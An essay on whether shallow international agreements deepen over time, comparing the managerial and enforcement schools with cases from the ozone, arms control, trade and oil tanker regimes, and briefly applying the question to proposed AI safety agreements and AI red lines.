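# Starting with shallow international agreements and deepening them later

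## The strategy and the terms needed to judge it

International agreements often begin with modest duties. Governments that cannot agree on strict limits sign a text that most of them can accept, set up regular meetings and reporting under it, and return to the harder terms later. Diplomats have done this on issues including air pollution, trade and the climate. The case for this strategy rests on the prediction that the weak agreement will help bring about a stronger one. If that prediction is wrong, negotiators will have spent years and political attention on a text that changes little, and may have given up a better one.

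In March 1985, delegates at a United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) conference in Vienna had a draft convention on protecting the ozone layer, which set no limit on any chemical, and an unfinished protocol to control chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the industrial gases suspected of damaging it. They could adopt the convention alone or wait until the controls were ready. They chose to adopt it, and the conference's final act, in UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), contains a resolution to continue negotiating the controls.

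Governments now face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. In the Paris Declaration on AI safety and security, published on the Dutch government's website, Government.nl, on 10 November 2026, the signatories say they aim to lay "the necessary foundations for safe adoption". Two weeks later the head of the UN called on nations to establish AI safeguards within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). Governments could reach a modest agreement in that time, but perhaps not a demanding one.

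### Depth, breadth and compliance

The depth of an agreement is the distance between what it requires of states and what they would have done without it (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, 1996). An agreement is shallow if that distance is small or zero.

Suppose a government pledges to cut its emissions by 40 per cent over ten years, when cheaper clean power would have cut them by 38 per cent anyway. The pledge has a depth of two percentage points, the difference between those figures. If emissions fall by 40 per cent, the government has complied but has barely changed what it was doing. Another government pledges a cut of 30 per cent where emissions would otherwise have fallen by 5 per cent, a depth of 25 points. It achieves only 20 per cent, so it has broken its pledge, but its emissions are 15 points lower than they would have been.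 Compliance means only that a state does what the agreement requires, so a table of compliance rates would rank the first government above the second.

Breadth is the number and variety of states that take part. A shallow agreement with many members can achieve as much as a deep one with few. If ten states each cut emissions by 20 units more than they otherwise would have, they remove 200 extra units, the same as a hundred states that each cut 2 more. Negotiators often have to trade breadth against depth, since reluctant states will join only on easy terms. The trade-off may also appear later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the world trade system, explores the possibility that a regime becomes less able to promote cooperation as it admits members, even if breadth did no harm at the start. One response is sequential admission, in which a few willing states set demanding terms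 and admit others afterwards.

Depth is hard to measure because nobody can observe what states would have done without an agreement. Downs and his co-authors propose two rough baselines, the situation on the day of signing or a continuation of the trend before it. The 40 per cent pledge above has a depth of 40 points measured from the day of signing, but it may have a depth of two measured against a trend that already pointed downwards. Even a careful baseline can become outdated. START, the treaty on long-range nuclear arms between the United States and the Soviet Union, cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40. Those cuts are deep by either baseline, but Downs and his co-authors point out that both baselines describe the behaviour of a Soviet political system that no longer exists.

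Lawyers often use the word more loosely. Bodansky and Diringer (2010), in *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, call a regime (a set of agreements and institutions for one problem) deeper when its institutions gain authority, a voluntary text becomes law, its commitments become stricter or more precise, or its review and dispute procedures grow stronger. These changes may well lead states to act differently, but they need not. If the government with the 40 per cent pledge wrote it into a binding treaty, the regime would be deeper in the lawyers' sense, but the pledge would still require a change of two points. Growth in a regime's institutions is therefore weak evidence of growing depth unless someone has also estimated the change in behaviour.

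### Framework conventions and protocols

The strategy usually takes the legal form of a framework convention followed by protocols. The convention is a general treaty that sets aims, institutions and procedures. A protocol is a later treaty under it that sets specific duties, and states that join the convention can usually stay out of the protocol. Koivurova and Pölönen, writing on environmental treaties, describe the form as a way to make a regime adaptable from the outset. Negotiators also use it to divide a dispute into parts. According to *Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000), an article in the World Health Organization's *Bulletin*, the premise is that dividing obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces advances the overall goal.

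The *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (text reproduced by the Centre for International Law) is the model for this strategy. Article 2 obliges the parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, within their means and capabilities. They must adopt policies to control activities "should it be found" that these cause harm or are likely to. Other articles impose more definite duties to cooperate in research and observation, exchange information and report the measures taken. Article 6 creates a Conference of the Parties, a standing assembly of the member states, which must review both the science and the working of the treaty. Article 8 allows the Conference to adopt protocols, provided the members have had the text for six months.

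This machinery makes a second agreement easier to negotiate, because the members already have a secretariat, a meeting place and a procedure, and need not first argue about who should call the talks. But it does not oblige anyone to accept stricter terms. If consensus fails, three-quarters of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment to the convention, but the amendment binds only the states that accept it.

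States can also begin modestly with a voluntary code, as they did in the late 1980s for trade in dangerous chemicals and pesticides. Under the code, exporters were supposed to obtain the importing country's informed consent, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made that procedure binding. Or states can include a demanding duty in the first treaty but make it optional. Members of the European Convention on Human Rights could at first decline its court's jurisdiction, and Bodansky and Diringer recount how members accepted it one by one as confidence in the court grew.

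### Coordination and the prisoner's dilemma

Whether an agreement needs penalties depends on the problem it addresses. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, distinguish two relevant situations.

In a coordination game, every party wants to follow the same rule as the others. Drivers may disagree about whether the left or the right side of the road is better, but once a country has chosen, no driver gains by using the other side. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs 1998) lists the rules for bank transfers between states, emergencies at sea and notice of nuclear accidents as international examples. States may bargain hard over which rule to adopt, but once they have agreed, the agreement is largely self-enforcing.

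In a prisoner's dilemma, each party wants the other to keep a promise but would like to break it itself. Suppose two states each get 3 points a year if both limit their weapons and 1 point if neither does. If only one arms, it gets 5 points and the other gets 0. In a single year, a state gets more points by arming whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both therefore arm and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3.

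The promise can hold if the states face the same choice every year. Suppose each state will stop cooperating for good once the other has cheated. A state that cheats then gains 2 points this year and loses 2 in every later year, so it does better to cooperate if each year matters more than half as much to it as the year before. Milder threats can work too. The best known is tit-for-tat, in which a state begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. A state can also link the penalty to a different issue, for example by withholding a loan or halting talks on another matter when it catches another state polluting. But the threatened penalty has to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the other parties must be able to detect the cheating.

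New institutions tend to start with coordination problems. Downs observes that early agreements in young bodies such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations often contain little more than principles or a forum for talks, so members have little reason to violate them. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence of how they will behave when a later agreement gives them something to gain by cheating. A strategy of starting shallow usually has to move from coordination problems to problems where states can gain by cheating.

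### The rival claims

Supporters of the strategy argue that taking part in a weak agreement prepares states for a stronger one. Bodansky and Diringer say that members can try out a policy, learn more about the problem and see whether the institutions treat them fairly before they promise more. Proponents of the transformational argument go further and claim that joint deliberation and shared information change what governments want. The managerial school, which traces most breaches to ambiguity, weak capacity or delay, similarly prefers help and negotiation to punishment.

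The enforcement school replies that high compliance with shallow agreements reflects selection, because states agree to terms their incentives already support. Deeper terms make cheating more profitable. In Downs's example, a state that would save $20 million by violating a pollution agreement needs a bigger deterrent than one that would save $2 million. On this view, a shallow agreement stays shallow unless states strengthen the penalties or their incentives change.

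Each side accepts the other's strongest examples. Bodansky and Diringer write that regimes do not inevitably evolve, and that some go backwards. Downs and colleagues accept that new technology, prices, ideas and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. They disagree about how much, if at all, the first agreement contributes to these changes.

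The same disagreement bears on proposals for AI red lines, which are agreed prohibitions on specified AI behaviours or uses. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is a campaign that began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, describes its demand as categorical prohibitions on what an AI system may be built or used to do. The Union lists the dangers as cyberattacks, help for non-experts in making biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and the loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. The depth of a red line depends on how much it changes what governments or developers would otherwise do, not on how absolute its wording is. A ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons has no depth for a government that never meant to allow it, whereas a ban that forced a leading developer to abandon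 a system it was about to build would be very deep.

### Three explanations for an agreement that grew deeper

When a strict agreement follows a weak one, there are three possible explanations, and only one is that the weak agreement helped bring about the strict one. Each has different implications for anyone deciding whether to sign a weak agreement.

The first agreement may have caused the deepening by producing knowledge, trust or institutions that changed what its members were willing to do. Alternatively, costs or politics may have changed for unrelated reasons. Downs gives two examples. The Paris Commission, which regulated marine pollution, banned oil-based drilling fluids for new oil and gas wells after companies had developed water-based ones. Reconnaissance satellites made arms control easier by reducing the need for inspectors on the ground. Or the parties may have planned the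 deeper agreement from the start, with the weak one as the first stage of a bargain they already wanted.

| Explanation | When governments change position | States outside the agreement | Records from the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first agreement caused it | After joining, and after its research or meetings yield something new | Similar outsiders move later or less | Officials cite findings or contacts that came from the agreement |
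| Outside changes caused it | After a shift in technology, prices or domestic politics | Outsiders that face the same shift move too | Officials and firms cite new substitutes, costs or elections |
| The parties had planned it | Before the first signing | Little guidance either way | Drafts, mandates and dates for the sequel already exist |

The comparison with outsiders is the most useful of these tests and the easiest to misread. States that join an agreement may already be keener on its aims than those that stay out, so a researcher has to check whether the two groups were changing in the same way beforehand. Downs argues that campaigners and the press carry information to non-members, so membership should make little difference to what governments learn. This is a fair objection to the claim that members learn more. But if the treaty's own research persuaded members and outsiders alike,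 the two groups would change together and the comparison would miss a real effect. To identify the treaty's part, a researcher would have to trace where the research came from and who paid for it.

More than one explanation can be true of the same agreement. The Vienna resolution of 1985 authorised UNEP's director to call a conference on a CFC protocol, "if possible in 1987", and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol that year. The plan explains when the talks took place, but it cannot by itself explain why they succeeded, because the same resolution records that negotiators had already tried and failed to finish a protocol. Something else must have changed between the two attempts. Cases in which governments planned a follow-up agreement and never got one are therefore as informative as the successes. If two agreements had similar institutions and plans but only one grew deeper, some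 other difference between them must explain why.

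## Why shallow agreements might deepen

The case for starting with a weak treaty often rests on the view that states generally try to do what they have agreed to do. Chayes and Chayes (1993), who gave the managerial school its best-known statement, make this assumption in *On Compliance*. If most breaches are practical problems rather than acts of defiance, the members of a modest treaty can solve them together and take on stricter duties as they gain experience.

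They assume that states usually comply with treaties but do not claim to have shown it, because they argue that nobody could measure compliance across all treaties. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to weigh the violations against the compliance. They think the opposite assumption, that states keep their word only when it suits them, is equally impossible to test, and they prefer their own because it is more useful to people who draft and run treaties. That is a reasonable basis for giving advice, but it is not evidence that weak treaties lead to strong ones.

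### Why states comply, and why they sometimes fail

Chayes and Chayes give efficiency as one of three reasons to expect states to comply with treaties. Officials have too little time to reassess the pros and cons of every treaty, so they usually follow the existing rule, and a colleague who wants to break it has to persuade them first.

Another reason is that states help to write the treaties they join, so the terms tend to suit them. Negotiations also involve so many people that they may change what a government thinks its interests are. Before the Vienna talks on the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the American position with nine other bodies, including NASA and the Office of Management and Budget.

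The third reason is a sense of obligation. If the Soviet Union had built a missile defence system when no treaty forbade it, the United States would have responded with weapons of its own. Building the same system in breach of the 1972 treaty against such defences would have endangered the two countries' cooperation on everything else.

The argument from interests also fits the enforcement school's view that states comply because they chose easy terms. Chayes and Chayes acknowledge that states can keep a treaty without solving the problem it addresses. They note that the members of the whaling convention stayed within their quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

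They trace most breaches to ambiguous terms, limited capacity and time lags. For example, world trade rules at the time prohibited import quotas, so the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese steelmakers to "volunteer" to limit their sales to the United States, and lawyers could argue either way about whether this broke the rules. Limited capacity explains many gaps in reporting. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their CFC use, and most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Time lags arise because large changes take years. The START treaty gave the superpowers seven years to make their cuts, so halfway through, both sides would have been well above the final limits.

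The remedies for noncompliance depend on its causes. Better dispute settlement procedures can clear up ambiguity, money and technical advice can build capacity, and transition periods can give states time to comply. When states are open about what they are doing, others can more easily tell an honest failure from a deliberate one. They can then press the offender to explain itself and deal with its excuses one by one, until it has to either comply or openly defy the treaty.

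Chayes and Chayes cite the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which stood 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although the missile defence treaty required such radars to be on the edge of the country. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but finally admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. It had a reason to do so besides persuasion, because the United States had made progress on future arms agreements depend on the outcome.

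Downs replies that ambiguous treaty terms and states' incapacity to comply are partly the states' own choice. Negotiators may leave a term vague because they could not agree on a clear one, and governments decide how much money and supervision to devote to a treaty. His argument suggests testing whether the parties can clarify a vague term quickly once it causes trouble. They should be able to if the vagueness was an accident, but will probably fail again if it covers a disagreement. He also warns that when states that fall behind receive aid, others may conclude that falling behind is not so serious.

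The steel quotas fit his account better, since American lawyers designed the arrangement to get around the rule. The missing CFC reports fit the managerial account better, and the members' efforts to help had some success. The managerial remedies therefore seem most useful where governments want to comply but cannot. But a government that fully meets its modest duties may still not want to accept harder ones, and helping it comply will not change that.

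Chayes and Chayes recommend starting with easy obligations because a treaty that aims for universal membership has to suit states with little money or expertise. Members then take on harder obligations as they gain experience. In an early example, members of the International Labour Organization at first promised only to submit its proposals to their legislatures or other competent authorities. The organisation later drafted a long series of specific conventions on workers' rights.

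### Research, and trial and error

Shared research can deepen an agreement if governments are holding back because they doubt the problem is serious. Bodansky and Diringer cite the 1979 convention on acid rain, whose members began with monitoring and research and later added limits on particular pollutants. Lawrence Susskind, a specialist in environmental negotiation who criticises weak first treaties, concedes part of this argument in *Strengthening the Global Environmental Treaty System*, a 2008 article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology. He writes that countries rarely have the results of a worldwide research programme when they negotiate a convention, because they have little chance of raising the money for one until the convention exists.

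This mechanism works only if uncertainty is the main obstacle. A government that accepts the science but does not want to pay will not change its mind because of another report. Governments also have to believe the results, and Susskind describes "instructed science", in which governments make their experts take positions against their own judgement and replace those who refuse. The treaty also has to lead to research that would not have happened without it. UNEP brought governments together to draw up a plan of action on the ozone layer in 1977, eight years before the Vienna Convention, so at least some shared inquiry needed no treaty.

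Trial and error is useful when governments agree that a problem exists but do not know which rule will work. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (De Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) describes a kind of international governance in which participants continually revise their practices. Chayes and Chayes's history of oil pollution from tankers shows that this can work but may take decades. From 1954, governments limited the oil that a tanker could discharge with its ballast water. They tightened the limits several times with modest results, because nobody could easily check what captains did at sea. In 1978 they instead required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep the water away from the oil. Inspectors could easily see whether a ship had the tanks, and compliance came close to 100 per cent.

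Trial and error works only if members can see that a rule is failing, find out why and change it. They must also be able to tolerate the delay, which in this case was 24 years. That may be too long if the problem causes irreversible harm in the meantime. The trial also has to resemble the later duty. Governments that volunteer for an easy rule may be unusually willing, so their experience may be a poor guide to how reluctant governments would respond to a demanding one.

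### Trust and the European Court of Human Rights

States are often unwilling to give power to an institution before they have seen it at work. Bodansky and Diringer give the example of the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that governments have violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Governments adopted the convention in 1950 but took eight years to set up the court. It decided its first case two years later, and another eight years passed before it found a violation. By 1970 it had issued only nine judgments, and many member states still did not accept its jurisdiction. By 2010 it was issuing more than 1,500 decisions a year, and every member state accepted both its jurisdiction and the right of individuals to complain to it.

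A new court earns trust by deciding cases, but it receives few cases until governments trust it. The convention's optional terms, which also covered individual complaints, let a few willing governments supply the early cases while the others watched. In the 1990s the members abolished a separate human rights commission and created a single court to hear all complaints. Bodansky and Diringer see this as recognition of a position the court had already gained in practice.

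The growth in decisions may reflect greater trust among governments, but it may also reflect better-informed citizens and lawyers, or the many countries that joined the convention after the Cold War. Bodansky and Diringer say that the reasons are complex and that trust is a basic one, but they do not measure how much of the growth it explains. Governments' acceptance of the court's jurisdiction is better evidence of trust, because each government chose to let outsiders judge its conduct. However, the court did not rule against any government until 18 years after the convention was adopted, so the states that accepted its jurisdiction early had seen little of how it would treat them. They may have accepted because they expected to lose less than other states.

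A track record builds trust only if it covers the kind of decision that states are worried about. The court's later record did, because the court ruled on complaints against member states. A government would learn much less from years of well-run meetings about whether an institution would treat it fairly in a serious dispute. Some states must also be willing to accept such decisions before others do, and the others must regard the results as fair.

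### New institutions and new supporters

Members sometimes give a treaty body powers they did not write into the treaty. Bodansky and Diringer describe how the members of CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, created a Standing Committee in 1979 to act as an executive. The committee began to review how individual countries were performing and later to recommend that members suspend trade with persistent offenders, a penalty the treaty does not specifically mention. The governing board of the International Monetary Fund had the power to interpret the founding agreement, and it used that power to decide whether it could attach economic conditions to the money members drew.

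This route avoids ratifying an amendment, which is slow and which an unhappy government can block or ignore. But the founding treaty must grant some open-ended power, and governments that foresee how others might use it may refuse or demand a right to opt out. Governments are more likely to accept an unwelcome decision if they value membership more than they dislike the decision. Personal ties can also help. Chayes and Chayes quote an observation that early meetings on the world trade agreement resembled a reunion of the people who had drafted it, many of whom would have been embarrassed to see their own governments break its rules.

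A first agreement may also strengthen people at home who want a stricter one. It can give campaigners an official standard to cite and national reports to criticise. Chayes and Chayes attribute the tougher rules on oil tankers partly to domestic politics, as environmental groups gained strength against shipping interests and the big oil companies changed sides under pressure. They also call human rights agreements an important catalyst of the revolutions of the 1980s in Latin America and eastern Europe. They don't show how much of the change in either case came from the agreements. Environmental groups were gaining influence on many issues in those years, regardless of any treaty on oil.

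Downs suspects that growing trade strengthens exporters against firms that compete with imports, which makes governments more willing to open trade further. He presents this as an economic alternative to persuasion. But if early tariff cuts caused some of the growth in exports, the first agreement helped to create supporters for the next one. For this to work, the agreement must change something that matters to potential supporters, such as their profits or the information they have. They must also be free to organise and must gain influence faster than the opponents whom stricter rules would hurt.

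### The transformational argument

Bodansky and Diringer concede that nothing forces a regime to evolve, and that much depends on whether the political will to address the problem grows. This is a large concession because that will may grow for reasons unrelated to the first agreement.

Bodansky and Diringer's examples include reversals. In 1966, after a French boycott, members of the European Economic Community agreed to postpone majority votes whenever a government felt that very important interests were at stake, which in effect gave each government a veto. Bodansky and Diringer also suggest that regimes can fail by moving faster than politics allows, and that this may have happened to the climate regime. That explanation is hard to test, because almost any failed attempt at a stronger agreement can look premature afterwards.

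Supporters of the transformational argument say that deliberation under the agreement can create the missing will. Downs, a critic, identifies four design rules that these supporters often recommend. Membership should be universal or nearly so, because the reluctant governments' preferences most need to change. The first duties should be soft, with few if any targets or deadlines, so that joining demands little. Decisions should require near-unanimity, or at least a large majority, to reassure governments that others cannot easily impose stricter terms on them. Members should respond to failures with negotiation rather than coercion, because accusations may end the open discussion on which the process depends. Some supporters would even speak of "implementation" instead of "noncompliance".

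The rules on membership and voting make it easy for states to join but hard for the agreement to deepen. If a treaty has a hundred members and three-quarters must approve any change, 26 governments can block it, and if approval must be unanimous, one can. Deepening therefore depends on persuading almost all members, including those that were least interested at the start.

Downs doubts that deliberation is so reliable. He points to long and fruitless talks between the two Koreas, between China and Taiwan, and between Greece and Turkey over Cyprus. These are disputes about sovereignty, so they are weak evidence of how governments might come to agree on pollution limits. His argument about delay is stronger. He asks how much more slowly European integration would have moved if France and Germany had begun with a weak agreement that Britain found unthreatening, then waited for talks to change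 British minds. His data on environmental treaties also support starting with smaller and stricter agreements.

Some of the managerial school's own cases also fit poorly with the rule against coercion. After years of fruitless appeals, Japan joined a temporary ban on whaling when the United States threatened trade sanctions. It accepted a ban on ivory imports after the United States hinted at sanctions and other CITES members threatened not to hold their next meeting in Kyoto. Chayes and Chayes, who report both episodes, prefer persuasion but allow for pressure in extreme cases.

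### Susskind's objection and the reply

Susskind complains in his 2008 article that the usual procedure of a convention followed by protocols produces weak treaties slowly. He writes that countries typically talk for a decade or more before they adopt a convention, which does little beyond declaring that a problem exists and urging action. Many treaties also set goals so modest that full compliance would not reverse the damage, and political leaders can take credit at home for signing a treaty they do not intend to ratify.

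Drennen (1994), reviewing Susskind's book *Environmental Diplomacy*, explains how consensus weakens a treaty's text. Any government can hold up agreement among some 170 countries by putting square brackets around a word or article it finds unacceptable. In the talks on the 1992 climate convention, several European governments wanted specific commitments, but the United States would accept only a general treaty or none. With the Earth Summit approaching, the Europeans gave way. Some critics thought no agreement would have been better, but Drennen and others cautiously welcomed the result because governments would have to publish their plans and meet regularly.

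The reply to Susskind is that nothing stronger was available. Bodansky (2012), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, defends the later system of voluntary climate pledges in a similar way. He argues that the pledges revived stalled talks and gave countries time to learn and build trust, although they were unlikely to cut emissions enough by themselves. This reply is persuasive if the only alternative was no treaty, but less so if a smaller group could have gone ahead with stricter terms, or if a weak treaty made governments less willing to try again. Even where the reply holds, it shows only that the weak treaty was the best one available at the time, not that it would deepen.

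Susskind proposed a procedure that would depend less on governments changing their minds later. As Drennen describes it, talks would begin once half of the UN's members agreed that a threat might require action. Governments would have six months to define the threat and the principles for dealing with it, then up to two years to negotiate commitments. Half of the participants could approve the text, so a single country could no longer block it. They would also agree in advance on several protocols, each of which would take effect if a particular event occurred. Drennen's example is a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions if an international scientific body found, before 2005, that the world had warmed by one degree.

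A conditional promise of this kind may be easier to accept than an immediate one, especially for a government that doubts the event will happen. But Drennen warns that governments might struggle to agree on the triggers, and could act too late if they set the triggers too far in the future. He also doubts that other countries would go ahead without the United States, because they would lack the money to carry out their commitments. And once the event occurred, each government would still have to decide whether keeping its promise was in its interest.

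## Why initial incentives might fix the depth of cooperation

The enforcement school begins its analysis with a government's decision whether to keep its promise. On this view, states' good compliance with easy terms is poor evidence of how they would treat stricter ones.

### The selection problem

Downs and colleagues explain the problem with a story about a school board member who has supported cuts to music teaching. To test a music teacher's claim that such cuts will ruin school orchestras, the board member attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 per cent less, and fifteen in a district that has kept its budget. The players make few mistakes in either place, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter. But orchestras do not like to embarrass themselves, so those in her district may have switched to easier music, playing Haydn instead of Mahler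 or Stravinsky. She cannot learn what the cuts did by counting mistakes unless she allows for the difficulty of the pieces.

Governments seldom spend years negotiating terms that they expect members to break, so most existing treaties are fairly easy for their members to keep. High compliance with few penalties could mean either that states would keep any agreement without penalties or that they sign only agreements that need none. A government that has a modest treaty and hopes for a strict one needs to know which is true, but it cannot tell from the compliance rate, which would be the same in both cases.

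Counting punishments does not show whether penalties matter either. Downs points out that nobody has to carry out a threat that works. Punishments would be rare whether penalties were irrelevant or deterred almost everyone.

Compliance rates can also understate a treaty's effect. Meyer (2014), in *How Compliance Understates Effectiveness*, argues that states often break rules to renegotiate them, so a treaty with many breaches may still have changed what states do.

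### The tariff model

Downs and colleagues explain why depth should matter with a model of two countries that tax each other's goods. Without a treaty, each charges a 100 per cent tariff. Both would be better off if both charged less, but each would do better still by keeping its tariff high while the other country lowered its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which the countries can cut their tariffs by any amount.

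A treaty sets the same tariff cut for both countries. If one country breaks it, both go back to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods and then return to the treaty. In the harshest version, which game theorists call the grim strategy, they never return. A country that cheats gains once, then loses the benefits of the treaty for as long as the punishment lasts. The treaty holds if that loss is at least as large as the gain.

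The discount factor measures how much less governments care about future losses than about present gains. The model uses 0.95, so a loss of 100 counts as 95 today if it comes one period from now, and as about 90 if it comes two periods from now.

Under these assumptions, a 5 per cent cut in tariffs needs two periods of punishment to hold. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even endless punishment can support a cut of at most 37.19 per cent. Both countries might prefer a 50 per cent cut to none, but neither could trust the other to keep to it.

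The limit exists because the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. At 100 per cent, each government's tariff is the one it prefers given the other's, so a small cut barely lowers its payoff and reversing that cut gains it little. Each further cut of the same size lowers its payoff by more. The treaty's benefit comes mainly from the other country's lower tariff. This benefit is significant from the first percentage point but grows more slowly than the gain from cheating. In the quadratic approximation of payoffs in the paper's appendix, doubling the cut quadruples the gain from cheating.

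The table shows the arithmetic for invented payoffs of the same general form, with the same discount factor and each period treated as a year. For a cut of *x* per cent, the yearly benefit is 3.8*x* − 0.05*x*² and the gain from cheating is *x*². The results are close to the published ones.

| Cut in tariffs | Yearly benefit to each country | One-off gain from cheating | Years of punishment needed |
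|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 25 | 2 |
| 10% | 33 | 100 | 4 |
| 20% | 56 | 400 | 10 |
| 30% | 69 | 900 | 23 |
| 38% | 72 | 1,444 | No length is enough |

With a 5 per cent cut, the cheater gains 25 and loses about 17 in present value from one year of punishment. A second year raises the loss to about 33, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. If the punishment never ends, the cheater loses 19 times the yearly benefit. For a 38 per cent cut, that loss is about 1,370, which is still less than the gain from cheating.

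Suppose the two countries have kept a 5 per cent cut for ten years. We would expect them to comply when a breach brings two years of punishment, so their record does not make a 20 per cent cut any safer. To hold that cut, they would have to threaten each other with ten years of high tariffs. But the payoffs in the model never change, so experience cannot affect what the countries want. The model supports the claim that deeper terms need stronger threats if preferences stay the same, but it is not evidence that they do.

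The penalty need not match the harm that the cheater caused, so governments could in principle deepen a treaty by agreeing on harsher penalties. They often have reasons not to, because political leaders know that they may want to protect a struggling industry themselves in a recession. Downs and colleagues suggest that leaders therefore set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can still break the rules in such cases. If so, the members of a shallow treaty may resist the penalties that would allow it to deepen.

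### SALT, INF and START

If depth requires enforcement, deep agreements without it should be rare. Downs and colleagues look first at American arms control agreements since 1945. The 1972 interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) froze the number of launchers for long-range land-based missiles. The United States was not building any at the time, and the Soviet Union could finish those it had started. Both countries could add submarine-launched missiles, and the agreement put few limits on improving existing weapons.

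SALT II required significant cuts in launchers and bombers, but it allowed the number of land-based missiles with several independently aimed warheads to rise by 40 per cent between the signing and 1985. The total number of nuclear weapons, including the cruise missiles allowed on each bomber, could rise by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and colleagues quote the arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat, who noted that the limits closely matched the weapons programmes both sides had already planned.

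Later treaties were much deeper. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) treaty eliminated a class of missiles from Europe, and START cut long-range weapons by the amounts given earlier. Neither provided for enforcement, so they look like counterexamples. Downs and colleagues concede that there is "no easy answer", but they doubt that the treaties were as deep as they appear, because the Soviet baseline is outdated. They add that nobody would measure NATO's effect by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

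This reply is only partly convincing, because a Soviet government signed both treaties, INF in 1987 and START in July 1991. But that government was already changing course under Mikhail Gorbachev, so domestic change may still explain much of their depth. Informal enforcement probably explains less of it. Each superpower could have answered a breach by building more missiles, which counts as a penalty under the enforcement school's broad definition, but both could have made the same threat in the 1970s, when their agreements were shallow.

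The sequence from SALT I to START could also be a case of a shallow agreement that deepened. To show that the early talks contributed, a historian would need evidence that the talks made the later cuts easier for Gorbachev's government to accept, which the size of the cuts does not provide.

Downs and colleagues find that enforcement in trade and European integration grew stronger as the rules became stricter. Downs later reported a correlation of 0.74 between depth and enforcement in fifty environmental agreements. States evidently want penalties in many of their deeper agreements, but it is harder to show that the penalties make those agreements work.

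### Broken agreements and oil tankers

Downs and colleagues also examine agreements that states broke. Selection should distort this evidence less, because states have little reason to break agreements that do not tempt them to cheat. If the managerial school is right, ambiguity, weak capacity and delay should still explain most of the breaches.

The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was an unusually ambitious attempt to limit warships, and several members violated it. It allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came to nearly 36,000. One Japanese cruiser and one Italian cruiser were each 20 per cent larger than announced. The treaty left terms such as "naval base" undefined, but unclear definitions do not explain why these ships were so large. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations, and domestic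 politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

Fishing agreements had a similar problem. Members of eleven international fisheries commissions often broke the rules, although the richer members could have afforded to monitor their fleets. They saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen when other countries were likely to ignore the limits. Downs and colleagues chose these cases as counterexamples to the managerial school and do not claim they are typical.

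Oil tankers are a better test, because governments applied two kinds of rule to the same industry. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, explains that about 0.4 per cent of a tanker's cargo, or some 400 tons on an average ship, clings to the inside of the tanks after a delivery. Captains used to mix this oil with sea water when they cleaned the tanks or took on ballast, and pump the mixture overboard. Under the early discharge limits, ships typically released three to thirty times the legal amount, whereas nearly all owners obeyed the 1978 rule requiring separate ballast tanks.

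The tanks added $5 million to the price of a tanker and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and they brought the owner no economic benefit. Careful handling of the leftover oil could save as much as $17,000 a voyage. The industry therefore preferred discharge limits, yet it violated them while complying with the more expensive tank requirement. Part of the explanation may be that the saved oil belonged to the owner of the cargo, so independent companies that carried oil for others had less reason to save it.

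The managerial school can attribute this to the tanks being easier to inspect. The enforcement school replies that ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, costing its operator about $20,000 a day. Typical fines were much lower. When a ship exceeded the limit outside coastal waters, prosecution was left to the courts of the country where it was registered.

*Regime Design Matters* (Mitchell 1994) attributes the difference in compliance to the design of the rules, because the discharge limits and the equipment rule both gave shipping companies strong reasons to cheat and covered the same countries over the same period. This is strong evidence against the view that owners followed the equipment rule because it was easy. Mitchell describes the successful rules as a structure that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations". A captain could break a discharge limit on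 any voyage, but an owner could avoid installing the tanks only when ordering the ship. The equipment rule also made violations visible and carried the threat of detention, so the case cannot show how well visibility or the threat of detention would have worked alone.

How governments came to adopt the rule fits the enforcement school better. Most shipping states objected to the tanks and agreed largely to avoid an American proposal for double hulls, which would have cost even more. *Intentional Oil Pollution* (Mitchell 1993) describes how leadership passed from Britain, which was only moderately committed to the issue, to the United States, which had much stronger preferences and more power. Two decades of weak rules had not persuaded the reluctant states, and they gave way when a powerful state threatened them with something worse. The weak rules may still have helped, because by 1978 governments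 had long experience of how badly discharge limits worked.

### Sequential admission

If members' incentives limit an agreement's depth, it may be better to begin with the states that want strict terms and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue for this strategy of sequential admission in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*.

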